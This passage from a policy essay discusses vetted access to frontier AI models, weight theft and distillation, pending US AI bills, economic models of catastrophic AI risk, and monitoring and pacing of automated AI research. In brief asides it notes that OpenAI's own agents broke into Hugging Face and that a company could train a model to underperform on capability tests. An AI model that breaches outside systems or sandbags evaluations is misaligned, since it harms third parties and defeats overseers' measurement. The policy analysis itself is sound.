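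Withdrawing access only affects future use. Someone who had an agent write an attack program still has the program after the company closes the account. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't prevent every harm either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

Publishing the weights is the only one of these choices that a developer can't reverse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that a licence does little to prevent misuse afterwards. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but people allegedly used one of its models for Chinese military purposes.

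Developers can loosen their control over a model as safeguards improve. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra because the model had reached "critical" hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, with standard safeguards for most users.

### One model under two names

The clearest example of access control is a pair of models that Anthropic released in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They have the same underlying model and the same price. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

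For most other work, the difference between Mythos and Fable is small. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered.

Anthropic came to this arrangement gradually. In April it gave roughly 50 organisations access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Those organisations found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In June it released Fable 5 to the public alongside Mythos 5.

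The American export controls that interrupted access to Fable 5 three days later also covered Mythos 5, and they barred foreign nationals from using it even if they lived in the United States. On 26 June the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which regained access several days before the public regained Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

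The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide almost at once, but also that this is a blunt measure. The order did not affect Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, although Anthropic found that it was among the weaker models that could identify the same flaws.

### How Anthropic vets security teams

Since October, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos at one of three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

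- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they need background checks and evidence of their expertise. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
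- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Every level prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic generally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

The hospital that wants a security firm to test its network by breaking in doesn't need access to Mythos. The firm needs Red Team Access and a separate approval to work for customers. Its staff then run the model and give the hospital only results they have reviewed. The vaccine researcher could apply to a similar program for life scientists, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

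Vetting also changes how strict a filter should be. In the earlier example, one request in 100,000 was harmful, and the filter raised about 105 false alarms for each true one. If vetting cuts the harmful share to one in ten million, the same filter raises about 10,500 false alarms for each true one. It would then do little except interrupt honest experts, so loosening it makes sense. But a vetted expert who turns malicious could probably cause more harm than a novice.

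### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI let in more people than Anthropic from the start. In April it planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its hacking tools, while Anthropic was admitting about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI now has separate programs for security and biology.

| Program | Who can apply | What OpenAI considers | What approval unlocks |
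|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity, risk and planned defensive work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | The same | Fewer refusals on the strongest models, and access to specialised hacking models |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission | The main models for biology |
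| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | The organisation and its intended research | A biology model for everyday research |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations | The same, with additional review | Stronger biology models for advanced research |

The two Daybreak levels differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI tested its models on advanced security requests, such as getting round a login or combining several flaws into one attack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2% with Daybreak Blue. Blue switched off the filters around the model, but the model's training still made it refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red and was trained to accept such requests, completed 95%.

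The test behind the 2% left out the routine work most defenders do, so the result doesn't mean that Blue is useless. But Blue now helps less with the newest models. Under OpenAI's current rules, users need Red to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, and they need another approval on top of Red to use GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI monitors vetted users, and since September individuals in Daybreak have had to log in with a physical security key. In biology it also relies on the customer to monitor use. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to name someone who will watch for insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Rosalind Discovery has a weaker model than Rosalind Research but stricter monitoring, probably because its users have gone through less review.

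The main risk of this approach is that it depends so heavily on choosing the right users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the company trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and trusted access is its primary safeguard. A dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's login, would therefore meet few refusals. Identity checks can't remove the risk from dishonest employees. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an American army laboratory, who would presumably have passed any check of his employer and field of research.

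### Stolen and copied models

Access controls also fail if someone gets the model without permission. The most direct way is to steal the weights, which are a very large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Anthropic's September report describes thieves taking more data than that from one technology company. Sending a terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. If the developer's network lets only one megabit a second leave the computers that hold the weights, it takes three months, which gives the developer far longer to notice.

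Someone who steals a model avoids every safeguard but needs expensive chips to run it, so theft is more useful to a government or a large company than to a lone criminal. Even a model that a company has never released can be stolen.

Another way is distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic reports that copiers often do this on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and may release the copy without adequate safeguards. The company has blocked one widely known distillation technique for new accounts. Distillation copies less than theft does, because the new model learns only from answers the copier can get. If Fable refuses to explain something dangerous, its answers can't directly teach the copy how to do it, though the copy may still become a better programmer.

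### How much time restrictions buy

An attacker can also wait until an open-weight model is good enough. The AI Security Institute's latest comparison found that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. The lag varies by field. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

The time that a restriction gives a defender is

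$$W = L - d$$

where $L$ is the lag and $d$ is how long the defender waits for access after the first users get the model. Anthropic's first partners got Mythos Preview in April, so they could expect four to seven months before open-weight models caught up. A security team that had to wait for the wider program opened in October lost six of those months. Its head start was somewhere between one month and minus two, which means an attacker might have had an equally good model first.

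That calculation is a little harsh on Anthropic. As the Institute warns, open-weight models may take longer than usual to match the spring's large jump in hacking ability. Smaller teams could also use other companies' tools, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how customers of its code-scanning product benefited from Mythos 5 in August. But the calculation does show that slow vetting can use up most of the time a restriction is supposed to provide.

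Keeping the restriction for longer wouldn't help much. If time horizons for hacking keep doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months leaves attackers with models that can do tasks between about a third and a half as long as the best closed models can:

$$2^{-7/4.7} \approx 0.36 \qquad 2^{-4/4.7} \approx 0.55$$

Both kinds of model improve while the ratio between them stays the same, so the attackers' models keep getting more capable in absolute terms. Security depends on how many flaws defenders repair before an open-weight model can find them.

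The problem could be worse in biology, because half a year is enough time for a software company to repair many flaws but not for a government to build vaccine factories. If open-weight biology models are also only months behind closed ones, restricting the closed models does little unless open-weight developers hold back dangerous abilities too.

### The case against tight control

Critics of tight control worry about who ends up with the strongest models. A company can keep a model to itself and use it to get further ahead, or it can vet users and so decide which other companies may compete on equal terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to end vetted access at their discretion. Governments also gain power over access. The June order left foreign customers without Mythos after some American customers had regained access, and Anthropic also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1,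 to American organisations at first.

Vetting can also shut out honest people. OpenAI offers university laboratories a special route to GPT-Rosalind, but only in the United States. To get Red Team Access from Anthropic, a small security firm without an established credential needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, and a talented newcomer may have none of these.

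People can use open-weight models without anyone's permission. Özcan and colleagues report that the software site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with a surge of contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They concede that few studies directly measure the economic benefit of advanced open-weight models, so the size of the loss from restricting them is uncertain.

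The best-supported objection is that restrictions weaken defence. Axios reports that many defenders find the leading models often refuse their requests. If 50 organisations can find 10,000 serious flaws, thousands of organisations could probably find many more. The organisations that most need help, such as small hospitals and water companies, are the least likely to have staff who can fill in an application.

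Developers can answer part of this by sharing a model's results instead of the model. The security firm in the hospital example does this. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar scheme, in which approved security companies use the models to work for customers but don't give them access. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. These measures spread the security benefits but leave the same few companies in charge.

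Mistakenly restricting a harmless model is easier to correct than publishing the weights of a dangerous one, because the developer can release a restricted model a few months later but cannot take back published weights. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that developers open up a model in stages, as evidence of its safety accumulates. This seems right for models near the frontier, provided somebody outside the company can check the evidence. Otherwise a company could cite safety to justify keeping a model closed for as long as secrecy was profitable.

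Another proposal is to control physical steps first. A government could require screening of DNA orders and checks on customers of automated laboratories, while letting people use AI models more freely. These controls work whichever model someone uses, including stolen and open-weight ones, and they leave biologists free to ask questions. In biology, they are probably a better place to start than restricting models. However, they do nothing about computer attacks. They would also need to be in place before developers loosened their restrictions, and DNA screening is still not compulsory for everyone in the United States.

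### What the law requires now

Companies still make most decisions about who may use which model. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Government testing before release is largely voluntary in the United States. Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

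The European Union has the strictest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. For open-weight models, the code focuses on safeguards and documentation before release.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. These frameworks let outsiders check whether a company keeps its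 promises, but a company can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

### Three federal proposals

Congress has moved towards stronger powers in 2026. An early draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

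Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. As introduced, the bill required independent audits and public reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Trahan's revised version is one of three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. None has passed.

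| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for some harm |

The MONITOR Act protects best against an irreversible release, because the government decides before the weights or the service become public. It also does the most damage if the regulator is slow or too cautious. Without binding standards, the revised FRONTIER Act might leave developers less certain about what would get a model blocked.

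The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers a model's unintended actions against third parties, so it fits an incident like the Hugging Face break-in better than it fits misuse. The Act's evaluators could see models that a company uses only internally, which a check at release would miss. But most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and open-weight models could catch up with today's best closed models in a third to half of that time.

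Any power to block models depends on having people who can test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an earlier plan that relied on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, and a team needs three weeks to test each one. Testing all 30 models would take 90 weeks of work a year, or about two full-time teams. That is a small number of teams, but qualified testers are hard to hire, and a team that fell behind would either delay useful models or approve them without proper tests.

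People also disagree about who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, favours competing private verifiers because fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. Government testing looks better for now, because a private verifier whose income depends on a handful of AI companies has a reason to please them.

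No American law can recall weights that a foreign developer has already published. Congress could require American developers to get approval before publishing theirs, but it would need agreements with other countries, above all China, to keep that restriction effective for much longer than the present lag.

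## Weighing faster progress against catastrophic misuse

Rules about who may use an AI model leave open how fast companies should build the next one. Several economists have used simple economic models to weigh faster growth against the chance of a catastrophe. Many of these models treat the catastrophe as human extinction, whatever its cause. Deliberate misuse is one possible cause, which Jones lists in a 2026 talk alongside AI systems too powerful for people to control.

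### How long to keep taking the risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can use AI for as many years as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate $g$, but each year also brings a chance $\delta$ that everyone dies. After $T$ years the society stops and lives on what it has gained. It should choose $T$ to make

$$e^{-\delta T} \times u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

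as large as possible. The first part is the chance of surviving for $T$ years. The second is a person's well-being, $u$, at the consumption they have reached by then, starting from $c_0$.

Another year of AI raises consumption by $g$, but it risks the rest of everyone's life with probability $\delta$. The society should therefore continue until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so $v$ starts at roughly 6.

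Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, a figure he calls "completely made up". On these assumptions, the society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, a year of life is worth $v = 6 + \ln(c/c_0)$ years of consumption. For $v$ to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. Jones correctly calculates that this takes 40 years at 10% a year and that the chance of surviving them is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, so following this rule means accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

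The result is stranger when the yearly risk is lower. The table applies Jones's formula to two more values of $\delta$. Its last column uses a different utility function, in which each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the previous doubling.

| Chance of extinction each year | Logarithmic utility | Extra consumption loses value faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% total risk | 11 years, 5% total risk |
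| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 years, 10% | 1 year, 1% |
| 2% | Stop at once | Stop at once |

With logarithmic utility, the society accepts more total risk when AI is safer, because it keeps using the AI for much longer. That seems a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility for gains this large. In the last column, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, and few people would take a large risk of extinction for that.

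### What longer lives change

AI might also cure diseases. Jones considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. In some versions, AI also cuts deaths from other causes from 1% of people a year to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Value of extra consumption | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives |
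|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Falls faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Falls faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because a person can accept a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe in exchange for a lower chance of dying of cancer. Extra wealth, by contrast, adds less and less to a life that is already comfortable. In the middle row, cutting other deaths by only a tenth would double the acceptable risk to about 10%.

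Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He concedes that many people would consider extinction worse, and that view would lower all these limits. A bigger problem for judging misuse is that he treats the danger as fixed, although governments and companies can spend money to reduce it.

American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In his later talk, Jones says he thinks spending $100 billion a year on AI safety in the United States is easy to justify. At $10 million a life, that sum pays for itself if it prevents 10,000 expected deaths a year, which means lowering each American's yearly risk of dying by about one in 34,000. Nobody has shown that such spending would achieve this, but the target is modest if the danger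 from AI is anywhere near 1%.

### Science and engineered pandemics

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) uses forecasts of risk instead of invented figures. Science raises incomes and improves health, but it may also bring forward a "time of perils", when many more people can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy compares the world as it is with one where science pauses for a year, delaying both the benefits and the danger.

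The forecasts come from a tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters (people with a good record on short-term questions), and the rest were experts on the risks. In the table, the return on science is the good that a dollar of research does compared with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Forecast | Extra deaths a year, at today's population | Return on science |
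|---|---|---|
| No new danger | None | 69 |
| Superforecasters | About 170,000 | 68 |
| Experts | About 3 million | 48 |
| Break-even | About 10.5 million | 0 |

Engineered viruses would have to kill more than three times as many people as the experts expect before science did more harm than good.

Extinction changes the answer, because it also destroys the future. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 4,375, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 625,000. With the experts' figure, pausing science is better if the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present well-being. With the superforecasters' figure, that threshold rises to roughly 20,000 to 90,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the two groups' forecasts are a weak basis for a decision, because they differ by a factor of about 140 on an event that has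 never happened. Both groups also made their forecasts before agents could do much laboratory or design work.

The calculation depends on whether a pause would delay the danger. If the dangerous knowledge is already in published papers and AI will soon help people use it, pausing biology only delays cures. In that case, Clancy finds that science is worth doing at any level of danger, provided extinction is left out. The pace of AI would matter more than the pace of biology, but Clancy's model doesn't cover it because AI companies do most of their research outside the academic system he studies.

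### When going faster is safer

If further progress can end a dangerous period, speeding up may make it shorter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with danger that comes from technology people already have, such as nuclear weapons. Total risk is then

$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\, dA$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $\delta(A)$ is the yearly danger at that level, and $\dot{A}$ is how fast technology advances. The chance of surviving is $e^{-X}$. Advancing twice as fast halves the time spent at each level and so halves the risk. Stopping for good at a dangerous level makes catastrophe certain in the end.

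This helps only if some later level is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one will be, because richer people get less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they give up more for safety. Danger would rise at first and later fall. In their model, people have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls faster than it does with logarithmic utility. The same condition makes Jones's society cautious.

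The benefit of faster progress can be modest. In one example, where the danger today is 0.1% a year, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

Inventing can also be dangerous in itself. Suppose ten inventions each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, whether they take ten years or five. But if rushing doubles the risk of each, the chance falls to about 82%. In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

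A commenter on the 2019 forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises a strong objection to the expectation that wealth will bring safety. Rich countries may still build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments respond well to danger, and accept that bad policy could reverse their result.

Their main result also assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where they don't:

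$$\delta_t = \frac{A_t}{(1+t)^2}$$

In this example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of $A$. If $A$ grows like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, people may survive forever. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If AI finds new methods of attack much faster than people can build vaccine factories, the situation looks more like this example than like a balanced speed-up.

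### Adopting slowly while learning

Nobody may know at first how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. It may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. Each quiet year is mildly reassuring:

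$$\text{odds of a disaster after } t \text{ years} = \text{starting odds} \times e^{-\lambda t}$$

In the example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the yearly rate $\lambda$ is 0.05. The chance falls to 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. A disaster would cost each affected sector one to five times its output, and half the sectors that had switched would be unable to switch back.

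The best policy is to adopt the new technology in the least dangerous sectors first and add others as confidence increases. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In the published article by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), this result holds only when the possible damage is large.

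Some of the delay comes from the example's assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which leaves little reason to hurry. Under the paper's formula, at 2.6% growth, no sector should adopt it for about the first 18 years. AI agents already do some work better or more cheaply than people, so delaying them now gives up more benefit than in the example.

A more questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Much of the evidence on computer attacks came from companies monitoring how customers used their models. Attackers also don't wait for regulators, so a hospital that put off using defensive agents for 40 years would still face criminals with open-weight models.

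Acemoglu and Lensman's argument about companies holds up better. A firm that bears only part of the harm it causes will adopt a risky technology too early, and the most profitable sector may be one of the most dangerous. They suggest taxing the technology's use according to the harm it might do, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until more is known. Either seems more practical for agents than a slow rollout in every sector.

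### Why harm may come before the benefit

In the models of Jones and of Acemoglu and Lensman, growth starts as soon as people use the technology. But weak links may delay growth, and Jones argues in his 2026 essay that they could also bring harm sooner, because an attacker has to break only one. Suppose an economy has ten equally costly tasks that are poor substitutes for one another ($\sigma = 0.5$ in the earlier growth model). Perfecting one task raises output by 11%, while cutting one to a tenth of its normal level lowers output by 47%.

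The damage also depends on how long the link stays broken. A 47% fall in output reduces the year's total by 0.13% if it lasts a day and by 24% if it lasts six months. Jones's two examples, hacking the financial system and hacking a virology laboratory, differ greatly in how long the link would stay broken.

A bank's defence is mostly digital, so it can speed up along with the attack, and staff can restore lost records from backups. The argument is therefore weaker for organisations that keep good backups and install software fixes quickly than for a small water company with old equipment. Most of the attacks Anthropic reported in 2026 stole data, which hurts the victims but seldom stops production, so they are poor evidence that broken links will do great economic damage.

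A virus from a laboratory would be much harder to contain, because a vaccine takes months to test and make. But locked freezers, sealed rooms and alert staff can stop an attacker from getting the virus out, and agents can't remove those barriers through a computer. Jones's point therefore applies best to likely attacks when the target is digital, and to the worst attacks when the damage is physical.

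### Slowing everything or speeding defences first

Whether to slow AI depends on how defences progress in the meantime. Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous ability becomes widely available in 4 years and a good defence is ready in 10. Suppose also that each year in between carries a 1% chance of catastrophe.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
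|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | Year 4 | Year 10 | 6 | 6% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 | 3% |
| Everything half as fast | Year 8 | Year 20 | 12 | 11% |
| Only the danger comes twice as fast | Year 2 | Year 10 | 8 | 8% |
| Only the danger comes half as fast | Year 8 | Year 10 | 2 | 2% |
| Only the defence comes sooner | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 | 2% |

The numbers are invented, but they explain much of the disagreement. Slowing everything is the worst choice in the table, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would predict. Slowing only AI works well if people use the time to build defences. Building the defences sooner works equally well here, without losing any growth or medical research.

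An old objection is that nobody can separate good technology from bad. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that even military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. Clancy replies that several years could be very valuable if transformative AI is close. The objection is strongest for knowledge, since research on how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine maker and an attacker. It hardly applies to better ventilation, spare vaccine factories, DNA screening or installed software patches.

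Markets are unlikely to pay for enough of these, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't buy them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments use prizes, tax incentives, grants of computing power and commitments to buy a product once someone develops it. Jones raises the idea of taxing the chips that AI runs on and spending the money on safety, since AI companies don't bear the full risk of racing one another. A chip tax would also make defensive AI more expensive, so the tax's benefit would depend heavily on how well the government spent the revenue.

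### Monitoring and pacing automated AI research

Defences may still come too late if AI research speeds up sharply. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research, and to slow it if necessary. Their co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so at least some people inside the leading companies would accept such rules. (Established companies might also gain from rules that hold back newcomers.)

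For this monitoring, companies would report regularly to governments and outside auditors on how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers. They would also report incidents with models they use only internally, which current laws cover poorly. Governments could go further and place auditors inside companies, as American nuclear regulators place inspectors at power stations.

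This looks worth doing even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely. METR's assessment of Anthropic needed only a small team, which costs very little compared with training a model. Confidential reports to a government would keep the details from competitors, but the public would have to trust the government's interpretation of them.

Pacing would be more expensive. Chan and colleagues list several possible tools:

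- Companies might have to put strong monitoring in place before they scale up automated research.
- A government could limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period.
- Data centres could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs.
- Some tests could take place only on networks with no outside connection.

A limit on capabilities needs a measure that companies can't easily manipulate. For example, limiting gains on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to about 15 points a year would roughly return the company to the pace it had before late 2025. But a company could train a model to do worse on the tests, and one discovery can raise scores suddenly without a change in the pace of research. Limits on computing power would be easier to check, though they wouldn't restrict gains from better algorithms.

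By Jones's reasoning, postponing AI by a year would lead to roughly 40 million more deaths worldwide if AI would otherwise halve deaths from 1% to 0.5% of people a year. If we count only people alive today, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The actual number of added deaths would probably be much lower at first, because clinical trials and hospitals would slow the medical gains anyway. Anyone who also values future generations should accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

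Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. Published criteria, a time limit on each pause and court review would make that harder. A pause in one country could also let another country take the lead, so they propose starting now to develop ways to verify international agreements. Those preparations require few resources and do not commit anyone to a pause. A government that waited until research had sped up sharply would have little time to negotiate.
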